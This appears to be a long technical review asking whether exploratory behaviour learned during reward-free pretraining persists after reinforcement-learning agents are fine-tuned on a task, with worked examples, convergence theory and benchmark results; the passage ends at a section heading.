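# Does Exploratory Behaviour Outlast Reward-Free Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning?

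## Pretraining without task rewards, and what could remain of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as points scored in a video game or the speed of a simulated walking robot. Researchers also train agents for a while without a task. During that time, the training program computes a reward from the agent's own experience, for example by rewarding it for reaching new situations. Later, the program replaces this reward with one that measures success at a task. It is an open question whether the agent still explores after the switch in places where the task gives no reward for exploring. In the relevant experiments, researchers mostly report how well the agent did the task, not whether it kept exploring.

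### The parts of a learning agent

At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each next state. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, formalise this as a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

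The agent's policy maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. A value function estimates the return from a given state, or from a given action in that state. These estimates apply to one particular reward function, so if it changes, they are wrong until the agent has learned new ones.

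Many agents learn a policy and a value function together, using two neural networks called the actor and the critic respectively. After each step, the training program adjusts the critic to bring its estimate closer to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. It also adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic estimates to have higher value, so the reward affects the actor only through the critic. A replay buffer stores past experience, and the program draws random batches from it for these updates. Agents that take camera images as input also have an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of features.

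An agent that never tries anything unfamiliar will miss better options, but trying unfamiliar things means giving up reward in the meantime. Amin and colleagues call exploration reward-free when the task reward plays no part in the choice of actions. Such exploration may be blind, as in random movement, or guided by an intrinsic reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, distinguish task rewards from intrinsic rewards by their dependence on history. A task reward, also called an extrinsic reward, is a fixed function of the environment. An intrinsic reward, or bonus, depends on what the agent has already experienced, so the same event brings a large bonus the first time and a small one the thousandth. Programs often use a weighted sum of the two, r = αr_int + βr_ext. Reward-free pretraining sets β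 to zero. Fine-tuning, the later training on the task, makes β positive and sets α to zero or close to it.

Prediction-error bonuses reward the agent for reaching situations that a learned predictor gets wrong. The related information-gain bonuses reward experience from which the predictor can improve, so pure noise should bring little reward.

State-entropy bonuses reward an agent for spreading its visits over as many different states as possible. A state far from all others in the agent's recent experience receives a larger bonus than one with many close neighbours.

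In skill discovery, the policy receives a skill label as an extra input, and the agent earns reward when another network can identify the label from the visited states. Different labels therefore come to produce different behaviours.

Empowerment rewards an agent for being in states where its actions strongly influence what happens next. A robot in the middle of a room has more empowerment than one wedged in a corner.

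### The two phases

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that much later work follows. The program starts with random weights in the actor, critic and encoder, and an empty replay buffer. It adds a little random noise to each of the agent's actions. It stores each action with the observations before and after it, computes the bonus, and updates all three networks from random batches. After up to two million steps, it saves the weights. For each task, it loads a fresh copy of those weights, empties the buffer and runs the same loop for another 100,000 steps, this time with the task reward. It then measures the agent's performance on the task.

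The reward changes at the switch, but the dynamics stay the same. The simulated legs have the same joints and the floor has the same friction. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) used three settings that differ in how much else changes. In RoboDesk, a simulated desk with a robot arm, only the reward differs between the phases. Crafter, a survival game, generates a new map for every episode in both phases. In Meta-World, the arm stays the same but the objects in front of it are new. If an agent stops exploring in a setting like Meta-World, the reason may be the new surroundings rather than the missing bonus.

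When the program copies the critic for fine-tuning, the critic's estimates still predict future bonus. The actor learns from those estimates, so it keeps learning to earn a bonus that no longer exists until experience with the task reward corrects the critic. The update rules alone should therefore produce some exploration early in fine-tuning.

### What crosses the switch

Researchers choose which parts of the agent to keep, and only some parts could hold a disposition, a stable tendency to behave a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

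The encoder could not do so by itself, because it determines which differences between images the rest of the agent can respond to but does not rank actions.

The policy weights are the most direct way for pretrained behaviour to carry over, since they map situations to actions, but fine-tuning also changes them. Skill discovery produces several skills, and the usual practice, as Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, is to choose one as the starting point for the task.

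A value function, or critic, can preserve a disposition indirectly, because it ranks states by expected bonus and an actor that learns from it will move towards the highest-ranked states. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, tested which pretrained parts are worth copying, across many different bonuses. Agents that kept the pretrained critic did systematically worse, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch between bonus and task reward, and they discard it. Keeping the pretrained actor helped a little with a two-legged walker and a great deal with a four-legged robot, where the task rewards nearly every movement. It hurt performance with a robot arm that had to reach one particular spot. Their explanation is that an actor trained to seek unseen states repeatedly moves the arm away from the target.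 This result is about as strong as evidence of a lasting tendency can be when it comes from a task score, although the score alone does not show how the arm moved.

Some designs keep a frozen copy of the exploring policy alongside a new one. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2021), Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues use pretrained policies to explore during the task, with or without also copying their weights. The agent in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) adds the old policy's action scores to those of a new task policy and converts the sum into action probabilities, while only the new policy learns. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a scheme in which a new policy learns from scratch and the old one supplies exploratory actions. In Crafter, fine-tuning did poorly for every pretraining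 method compared. A frozen copy keeps its exploratory tendency by design, since no update can change it, so these designs don't show whether the tendency would have lasted in weights that go on learning.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what the environment will do next, without rating any outcome as better than another. A review, *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes agents whose exploration policy serves only to gather data for such a model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that work in this line stops using the exploration policy when fine-tuning begins.

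*Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment that shows why the distinction matters. Human participants learned two chains of states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. The experimenters then changed the rewards so that the second chain became the better one. A learner that plans with a model revises its estimate of the reward and immediately picks the second chain. A learner that has only stored a value for each starting point keeps picking the first until new experience updates that value.

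Models that also predict reward are an exception. Walker and colleagues used a MuZero-type agent, which plans by searching through imagined futures, and during pretraining they put the novelty bonus where the task reward normally goes. The agent's model therefore learned to predict the bonus, and a search that used those predictions would steer the agent towards novelty until fine-tuning had overwritten them. When the researchers reset the parts one at a time in Crafter, they found that the dynamics model and the policy that guides the search contributed most to the later score, while keeping the old reward and value predictions of the starting state made no visible difference.

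A recorded dataset does not carry over an agent's tendency to explore. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had an exploring agent collect a dataset, added the task reward to each recorded step afterwards, and trained a new policy on the result. The new policy never received an exploration bonus, but the exploring agent's behaviour still affected it through the data. On the reaching arm, data from random movement gave better results than data from any of the exploring agents, which had spent their time in useless positions outside the workspace.

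Two smaller carriers affect learning but not the next action. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, identify them as the running statistics that the training procedure keeps and any stored experience it replays. To attribute a tendency to the weights, an experimenter has to reset both or give the comparison agent the same ones.

### A robot that keeps opening drawers

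A robot arm might learn to open drawers during pretraining because doing so earns a novelty bonus. If its task is then to press a button on the desk, opening drawers earns no reward, but the arm may still open them now and then. Several things could have remained from pretraining, and they require different tests.

A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the result. If the arm has a habit of opening drawers, it pulls whenever it sees a closed one. It keeps pulling even if someone locks the drawers, at least until further training gradually removes the habit.

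A useful skill is the ability to open a drawer when there is a reason to. An arm that has kept only this skill does not open the drawers when the button is on the desk, but promptly opens one if the button is inside it.

If only a representation remains after pretraining, the network's features still distinguish open drawers from closed ones and handles from edges. The agent would therefore need fewer trials to learn a drawer task, but it may never touch a drawer unprompted again.

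A drive steers behaviour flexibly towards an outcome, in this case seeing something new. With such a drive, the arm moves on to the cupboard after opening every drawer, and it tries another way in if a handle jams.

Only the habit and the drive are dispositions, and only they could make an agent keep exploring where exploring earns nothing. The skill and the representation can each raise a task score without any tendency to keep exploring. Schulz and Scheuber similarly distinguish an ability, which for a trial-and-error learner is what it can do when rewarded for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Watching the arm is not enough to identify what produces its behaviour either. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that in people, the same action can come from habit, goal-directed control or both.

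Psychologists use outcome devaluation to distinguish habit from goal-directed action. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used this procedure with mice trained to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The researchers let the mice drink their fill of that flavour for 45 minutes, then counted their presses while the lever produced nothing. On another day, the mice filled up on a different flavour before the same test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been trained to press for, which marks their pressing as goal-directed. Equal pressing on both days would indicate habit.

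Withdrawing a novelty bonus is only partly like devaluing an outcome through satiety. Satiety makes the outcome itself less valuable, whereas switching off the bonus leaves the outcome unchanged, because the drawers still contain things the arm has not seen. If the arm keeps opening them, the cause could be either a habit or a drive. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to remove the novelty, for instance by letting the arm see the contents of every drawer beforehand. The arm would then keep opening drawers if it had a habit, but go elsewhere if it had a drive.

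Even in people, the devaluation procedure gives misleading results when the old outcome keeps some of its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, re-examined experiments in which many participants kept pressing a key for food after they were full, apparently out of habit. In their own version, with 107 students in the main analysis, the devalued outcome cost participants money. Habit-like pressing became much rarer, and the pressing that remained was more common among participants for whom the devaluation had worked less well. Many participants who had seemed to act out of habit probably still wanted the food.

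The inputs to a simple policy network give another reason to doubt that it could hold a drive for novelty. Novelty depends on where the agent has been, but the record of that, whether a table of visit counts or a predictor with its errors, belongs to the training program and is usually not part of the policy's input. The basic actor in Laskin and colleagues' procedure receives little besides the current encoded observation, so it cannot distinguish a drawer it opened and closed a minute ago from one it has never opened. Such a network can hold habits that look exploratory, such as moving outwards or pulling on handles, but to hold the drive it would need its own memory, or a world model together with some estimate of where that model is unreliable.

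### When to look, and what can mislead

Persistence means that the earlier behaviour still occurs after its bonus is removed, in situations where the task does not reward it. An experimenter can test for it at three times, and the results may differ.

At the switch, the experimenter runs the pretrained agent before any update from the task, to establish what exploratory behaviour there is to persist. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) includes such a check, with 50 paths sampled from the policy at the start of pretraining, at two intermediate points and at the end, for several bonuses. The check matters because many bonuses fade. In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), bonuses based on prediction error fell quickly as the predictors learned, and a bonus based on visit counts also shrank, though less. An agent may therefore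 finish pretraining with almost no remaining reward for exploring.

During fine-tuning, behaviour from pretraining competes with behaviour learned from the task reward. Most of the published evidence comes from this period and consists of scores. Laskin and colleagues considered measuring the diversity of the agent's experience directly, but found it hard to devise a general method and instead measured how well the agent performed after a short period of adaptation. An early and influential example is *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Its agent trained on curiosity alone in one map of the shooting game Doom, then on the task reward in another map with unfamiliar wall textures. It learned faster and reached a higher score than an agent trained on both rewards from scratch. The paper takes this as confirmation that the exploratory behaviour was useful. It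 may have been, but better visual features or skill at getting through doorways would produce the same learning curve.

The best time to test for lasting effects of pretraining is after the agent has learned the task, when its score has levelled off and the temporary effects of an outdated critic should be over. If the agent still opens drawers on the way to the button, and an agent that learned the same task without pretraining does not, the pretraining is the likely cause. Schulz and Scheuber ask for this kind of comparison, between repeated runs of a machine and repeated runs of an identical copy that lacks the history in question.

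Two confounds can produce apparent persistence at any of these times. One is that the task itself may reward exploring. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games and used the game score only for evaluation. With the better of their two main versions, the curious agent outscored random play in 75 per cent of the games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks and also earns points, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. An agent that keeps seeking novelty in Breakout after the switch is therefore doing what the score rewards. In some other games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Crafter's rules create the same confound, since they give a point for each kind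 of achievement the first time it occurs in an episode, which is close to a reward for variety. RoboDesk looks less prone to this confound, because Walker and colleagues found no correlation there between how often the arm happened to complete a task during pretraining and how much pretraining later helped with that task.

The other confound is that the agent may have failed to learn the task. If the task gives reward at only one spot and the agent never finds it, every reward the agent receives is zero. The critic's old estimates then fall towards zero everywhere, and a flat critic gives the actor no direction in which to change. The old behaviour can persist because nothing replaces it, which reflects the task reward rather than the strength of the disposition. Early training can also damage the capacity to learn. Schulz and Scheuber cite agents that overfitted to their first experiences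 and afterwards learned the rest of their task badly. A fair test would therefore compare agents with equal task scores, and would leave something unexplored within reach that takes a little time to visit and gives no reward.

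## Removing a bonus at once or by degrees

In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors, one to a side room and one to an exit, and the episode ends after either choice. During pretraining, the side room gave a novelty bonus, which left the agent's value for that door at 5. In the task, the side room gives a reward of 0 and the exit gives a reward of 1. The example is small enough that we can calculate by hand how long the agent keeps preferring the side room after the bonus is removed.

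### The junction

After each choice, the agent moves its value for the chosen door a fraction of the way towards the reward it received. That fraction is the learning rate, here 0.1:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

When the reward is 0, each visit to the side room removes a tenth of its remaining value, so 5 × 0.9ⁿ remains after n visits. Suppose the agent has already learned that the exit is worth 1 and is greedy, meaning that it always takes the door with the higher value. It then enters the empty side room 16 times before switching to the exit, because the side room's value is still 1.03 after 15 visits and drops to 0.93 after 16.

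The agent now stops visiting the side room, so the room's value stays at 0.93. Someone who tested the agent at this point would find no persistence. But if the exit's reward later drops to 0.5, the exit's value falls to 0.905 within two visits and the agent goes back to the side room. An agent without the pretraining would stay with the exit, because its value for the side room would have started at 0.

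A purely greedy agent that has never tried the exit, and values it at 0, instead keeps entering the side room forever, because the room's value shrinks with every visit but never reaches 0. Most programs avoid this by making some actions random. One random trip through the exit raises its value to 0.1, and the side room's value falls below that after 38 visits.

Elsewhere in the building there may be a second, identical junction that the agent never reaches during the task. Its side room keeps the full value of 5 through any amount of training, at least if the program stores each value separately. (In a neural network, training at one junction can also alter values at the other, because both depend on the same weights.)

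Researchers often reduce a bonus in small steps, called annealing, instead of removing it at once. Suppose the side room's bonus falls from 5 to 0 over 100 visits, or by 0.05 per visit. At visit 80 the bonus is down to 1, and the room is no longer worth more than the exit. But the agent's value for the room is a weighted average of past rewards, so it lags about nine visits behind the bonus. The agent therefore leaves at about visit 90, while the bonus is still 0.5, and no exploratory behaviour is left to observe when the bonus reaches zero.

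Annealing thus reduces persistence at this junction, but only because the agent keeps receiving a bonus for the behaviour until it gives the behaviour up. A faster schedule helps less. If the bonus falls to zero over 10 visits, the room's value is still 2.93 at the end, and the agent makes 11 more visits without reward. Annealing makes no difference at the junction that the agent never reaches. It also does not help the greedy agent that has never tried the exit, because the side room's value is 0.45 when the bonus runs out and then shrinks without reaching zero. In practice, the schedule usually follows the number of training steps or episodes, not visits to a particular room, so a rarely visited room may receive only a handful of updates while its bonus declines.

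An old value can therefore survive because it has had too few updates, because the agent never returns to the state, or because the agent has found no task reward that competes with it. Longer training fixes only the first problem. The experimenter has to start some episodes near the unvisited junction to correct its value, and add random actions to get the greedy agent to the exit.

### An experiment with tables of values

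Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, tested what happens when agents lose a bonus. Like the agent at the junction, these agents stored their values in a table and had a learning rate of 0.1. In one task, the agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The bonus was 0 the first time the agent used an action in a given state and −1 each time it repeated that action there. One agent learned one set of values from the sum of the task reward and the bonus. Another kept task values Q and exploration values U in separate tables and took the action with the highest Q + κU, where κ is the weight on exploration.

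After 30 episodes the researchers set the weight on exploration to zero and stopped all learning. The agent with separate tables continued to do well, since its task values had never contained any bonus. The other agent's returns fell sharply. It had lost a point for each repeat, which lowered its values for every action it had used often, probably including the steps to the goal. Because learning had stopped, the result shows that the values still contained the bonus at the switch, but not how long further training would have taken to remove it.

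A similar test used a taxi that earns 1 for delivering a passenger and loses 0.1 for each pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. Exploration stopped once the agent had scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row, and both kinds of agent reached that target in nine runs out of ten. Afterwards, the agents with separate tables averaged 0.08 per episode, while those with a single table averaged −33.26, though with a very large spread. At 0.1 per mistake, that average corresponds to more than 300 misplaced pick-ups and drop-offs per episode.

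Morere and Ramos also reduced κ gradually in the agents with separate tables, using the rule κ = 1/(1 + ct), where t is time. With a very large c, exploration ended almost at once, and returns quickly settled fairly close to the maximum. With c = 0.1, the agents did worse at first but later found a better policy. Slow removal can therefore be worthwhile even when the bonus is kept out of the task values, because the agent needs time to learn what earns reward.

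### What the theorems guarantee

Pretrained values are, from the point of view of the task, just unusual starting values. The best-known result on whether starting values matter is that of Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*. Their algorithm extends the junction's update to decisions with later consequences:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Watkins and Dayan proved that these values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that a table stores a separate value for each state-action pair, that rewards are bounded, and that every action is tried infinitely often in every state. The learning rates for each pair must add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls, and their squares must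 have a finite sum, so that noise averages out.

The proof uses an imaginary card game that also shows what happens to a pretrained value. Each experience goes on a card, with the most recent on top, and the bottom card lists the starting values. To evaluate an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action. The player then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α, the learning rate at the time of that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and continues from the next state, using only the cards further down. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting value. Watkins and Dayan showed that the algorithm's current estimates equal the optimal values in this game.

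After n visits to the side room, the search at the junction has a 0.9ⁿ chance of reaching the bottom card, and the same share of the pretrained value remains. If the deck holds no cards for a junction, the search always reaches the bottom card, so all of the pretrained value remains.

The theorem sets no deadline. Suppose that the learning rate is one half on the first visit, one third on the second, and so on. If this count restarts when the task begins, the agent leaves the side room after 5 visits. If the program instead keeps counting from 1,000 visits made during pretraining, the agent needs more than 4,000. Both schedules satisfy the theorem's conditions. (A constant rate of 0.1 does not, because its squares add up to infinity. The junction's values settle anyway, since its rewards never vary.)

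Fine-tuning falls outside the theorem for other reasons too. The greedy agent that never tries the exit breaks the theorem's condition of unlimited tries, even though it has only two options. The benchmark procedure of Laskin and colleagues allows 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, in environments with far too many states for an agent to visit each one even once. The procedure also uses neural networks instead of tables, and Watkins had shown before the 1992 proof that Q-learning may not converge when values are represented in other ways.

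Another line of theory asks which bonuses a program can add to a task without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the answer for what they called potential-based shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the side room has a potential of 5, every other state has a potential of 0, and the agent can walk out of the room again. Entering earns a bonus of 5γ. Leaving one step later brings a penalty of 5, which discounting reduces to 5γ, so the round trip adds nothing to the agent's return. The same holds for any loop, and every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it. Conversely, any state-based bonus of another form changes the best policy in some environment. An ordinary novelty bonus does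 not have this form, because it rewards arriving in a state without penalising leaving it.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves the claim in its title by comparing two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward, and the other instead starts with values that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Each experience changes both learners' values by the same amount, so the values always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, both learners choose each action with the same probability, whether they choose greedily or with the usual kinds of randomness.

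If a pretrained critic's leftover bonus had this form, it could change how fast the agent learns the task but not which policy is best. The bonus at the junction doesn't have this form, because both doors belong to one state and a potential would raise their values equally, whereas pretraining has left a bonus of 5 on one door and 0 on the other. Later researchers let potentials depend on the action as well. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best policy is then guaranteed to stay the same only if the program removes the potential from the final values. Ordinary fine-tuning does not do this.

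Wiewiora also discusses how starting values affect the search for a goal. Values that start too low can make the search time exponential in the number of states and actions, while values that start too high keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic. In the second case, the agent lowers the value of each action it tries and then turns to another.

A leftover bonus can have the same effect. If three side rooms, rather than one, start at a value of 5, the greedy agent at the junction rotates among them, always entering one of the least visited, and takes the exit only after 48 visits. This rotation depends entirely on the continuing value updates, though an observer might take it for a drive towards novelty. With learning switched off, the agent would enter the same room every time. Running a copy of the agent with frozen values is therefore an easy way to check apparent curiosity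 early in fine-tuning.

The policy an agent learns in limited training can also differ greatly from the best policy in theory. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid, where any step off the path sends the agent back. The networks with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes. The researchers then subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. This penalty does not change the best policy, which never leaves the path, but all six network types had a success rate of zero after 20 million steps. When the researchers added E3B, a bonus for observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, the networks with memory succeeded in 17 to 58 per cent of test episodes. E3B is not potential-based and is not guaranteed to preserve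 the best policy, but with the penalty in place the agents could not learn the task without a bonus.

### A bonus that the program keeps paying

Many programs add the bonus to the task reward throughout training. If the side room keeps giving 5 while the exit gives 1, entering the side room is the best choice under the combined reward, and further training reinforces it. The agent is then distracted by a reward it still receives. It would show persistence if it kept entering the side room after the bonus stopped, when each visit weakens that choice. Distraction and persistence can produce the same low task score.

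Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, measured how much random network distillation (RND), a type of prediction-error bonus, distracted agents from the task in 61 Atari games. They first built a small maze with a reward at the top and coloured dots along the bottom corridor. The dots changed position in every episode and never became familiar, so agents kept earning a bonus for seeing them. Agents trained on the sum of the task reward and the bonus did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

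Their remedy, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a constrained objective:

maximise the expected return from r_E + λr_I, subject to J_E(π) = max J_E

Here r_E is the task reward, r_I is the bonus with weight λ, and J_E(π) is the return that policy π earns on the task alone. The constraint limits the choice to policies that are optimal for the task, and the objective selects the one that collects the most bonus, so the bonus only decides between policies that earn the same task return.

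The best possible task return is unknown in advance, so EIPO estimates it with a separate task policy. A mixed policy learns from the reward (1 + α)r_E + r_I, where α is now an adjustable weight, not the learning rate. If the mixed policy gets a lower task return than the task policy, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If it gets a higher one, α falls and the bonus counts for more.

The mixed policy and the task policy take turns acting, and the experience each one collects trains the other. The task policy can thus learn from places that only a curious agent would have reached. The policies switch when the current stage no longer improves the objective. In the maze, α fell for roughly the first half million steps, levelled off when the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million.

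In Atari, each method had at least five runs per game, most of them about 49 million frames long. Averaged over the games, a run with the RND bonus had a 49 per cent chance of outscoring a run with the task reward alone, so the bonus made no overall difference. For EIPO the chance was 65 per cent. In individual games, though, the RND bonus had large effects in both directions. The table gives Chen and colleagues' mean scores for three games in which it was very harmful and two in which it was nearly indispensable. In the "rescaled" and "declining" columns, the program also normalised the task reward.

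| Game | Task reward only | Constant bonus | Constant bonus, rescaled | Declining bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Time Pilot | 19,545 | 9,181 | 21,409 | 20,034 | 21,039 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |

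In James Bond and Time Pilot, most of the harm came from the relative size of the rewards. Normalising the task reward restored the scores even though the bonus continued, and gradually reducing the bonus added nothing. In Elevator Action, normalisation helped little, and gradually reducing the bonus brought the score back to less than half of what agents achieved with the task reward alone. Early curiosity may have led the agents into behaviour that later training did not undo, which would be persistence. Alternatively, the shrinking bonus may have distracted them for most of the run and left too little time to learn the game. An experimenter could separate these explanations by removing the bonus completely, training the same agents further, and comparing their movements with those of agents that never had a bonus.

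Declining bonuses did better overall than constant ones in these experiments, but EIPO outscored the declining version 59 per cent of the time. A fixed schedule cannot suit every game. In Carnival, for example, the score jumped late in training as α fell and gave the bonus more influence. But EIPO never switches the bonus off entirely, and the researchers attribute a poor result in the racing game Enduro to this. They used a different curiosity bonus there, which conflicted strongly with the score.

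A bonus can also lower performance when the task reward already gives good guidance. In another version of the invisible-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues gave agents a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress. One type of network, RetNet, succeeded in 75 per cent of episodes without a bonus and 61 per cent with E3B, a bonus given at every step. With NovelD, a bonus given only for first visits within an episode, RetNet succeeded in 78 per cent.

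### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Another approach is to train the final policy without a bonus. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, train an exploring policy on the task reward plus a bonus and use it only to collect experience. A separate task policy learns from that experience using the task reward alone, so there is no bonus to remove at the end of training.

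One test used a corridor where the agent earns a point for reaching a goal and more points for staying there. In some versions the corridor continues beyond the goal, which gives a curious agent a reason to keep going. Single policies trained on the combined reward were very sensitive to the size of the bonus and how fast it faded. A small or quickly fading bonus produced too little exploration, while a large or slowly fading one disrupted learning. Separate policies worked across a wider range of settings, although in the corridor they also needed careful tuning.

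Using separate policies had a mixed effect on task returns. In the longest corridor with extra cells beyond the goal, an actor-critic agent with a prediction-error bonus had an average return over training of 0.64 with a single policy and 0.97 with separate policies. In a shorter corridor, with the goal equally far from the start but no cells beyond it, the agent averaged 1.16 with a single policy and 0.52 with separate ones. Returns varied widely in both cases. A version based on Q-learning did well in a different maze but failed in nearly all the corridors.

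The difficulty arises partly because the task policy learns from actions it might not have taken. The program corrects for this by weighting each experience by how likely the task policy was to take the same action, but these weights become unstable when the policies differ too much. The researchers therefore added a penalty for divergence between the policies, which made returns steadier. When the penalty applies to the task policy, it pulls that policy towards the exploring policy's actions, so the task policy could develop exploratory habits without ever having received a bonus. The experiments measured returns and the distance between the policies, which cannot show whether such habits formed.

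*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) describes an algorithm whose task performance depends on exploratory updates. The algorithm takes a base policy and applies several updates that increase a bonus. It then adjusts the base policy so that the same updates would produce a policy that is good at the task. In a two-parameter illustration, the base policy moves to a point from which the exploratory updates lead to the task optimum. Leaving out the updates at that point would lower the task return, because the base policy itself is not at the optimum.

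### Bonuses that fade or cancel out

Some bonuses need no annealing schedule. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) proved that information-gain bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards. Prediction-error bonuses are not guaranteed to do this in a noisy environment, because random events remain hard to predict no matter how often the agent sees them.

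If an information-gain bonus fades before the task begins, the critic's value estimates may have fallen with it, as the side room's value did during annealing. The critic is then less likely to sustain exploration, but the actor's policy may remain exploratory until the agent finds some task reward.

Behaviour that persists after a bonus is removed may not reflect a tendency to explore. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off the display. It can instead keep the display on and press buttons that produce digits and colours by a rule it already knows. Without the inspection, the agent cannot rule out a future ring, however long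 the alarm stays silent.

With a count-based bonus added up over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy provably skips the inspection, because the active display gives more varied observations. Rewards for surprising observations and for empowerment also favour the display. These results concern ideal policies, not trained networks, but they suggest that persistence could be misread in experiments. If an agent kept pressing the buttons after such a bonus stopped, its behaviour would have persisted, but as a preference for an active display rather than a drive to learn about the machine.

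Other researchers have modified novelty bonuses so that they don't change which policy is best, even while the agent receives them. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, add the bonuses to the reward during an episode and subtract them all, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. In two small grid tasks, this kept agents from settling on a poor policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the method so that the program can subtract each bonus at other times, such as after a fixed delay. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping instead lowers the bonus's weight by a fixed amount each episode until it reaches zero, ideally with enough training left for the agent to unlearn any bad habits.

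In 2025, Forbes and colleagues found that none of these methods could outperform a plain RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game that gives almost no reward until the agent has explored a good deal, but their own method did. It uses separate critic estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and it alters the bonus only where the bonus would change which actions are best, so the bonus can continue indefinitely without changing the best policy. The ideal form of this rule requires the true optimal values, but only the critic's estimates are available during training, and they are poor early on.

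Methods that keep the best policy unchanged while a bonus is applied cannot replace the bonus used in reward-free pretraining. Without a task reward, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal. A bonus that kept them all optimal would have to add up to the same total whatever the agent did, and the agent would have no reason to explore. Pretraining therefore requires a bonus that changes which behaviour is best, and the agent has to unlearn that behaviour during fine-tuning wherever the task requires something else.

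## The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Much of the evidence on fine-tuning after reward-free pretraining comes from simulated robots whose policies and value functions are neural networks. These experiments usually use the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which Laskin and colleagues released in 2021. They expected agents to learn tasks faster after longer pretraining, but often found no improvement or a decline. Exploratory behaviour that persisted into fine-tuning could explain the decline, but so could several faults in the learning process.

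### Bodies, tasks and training

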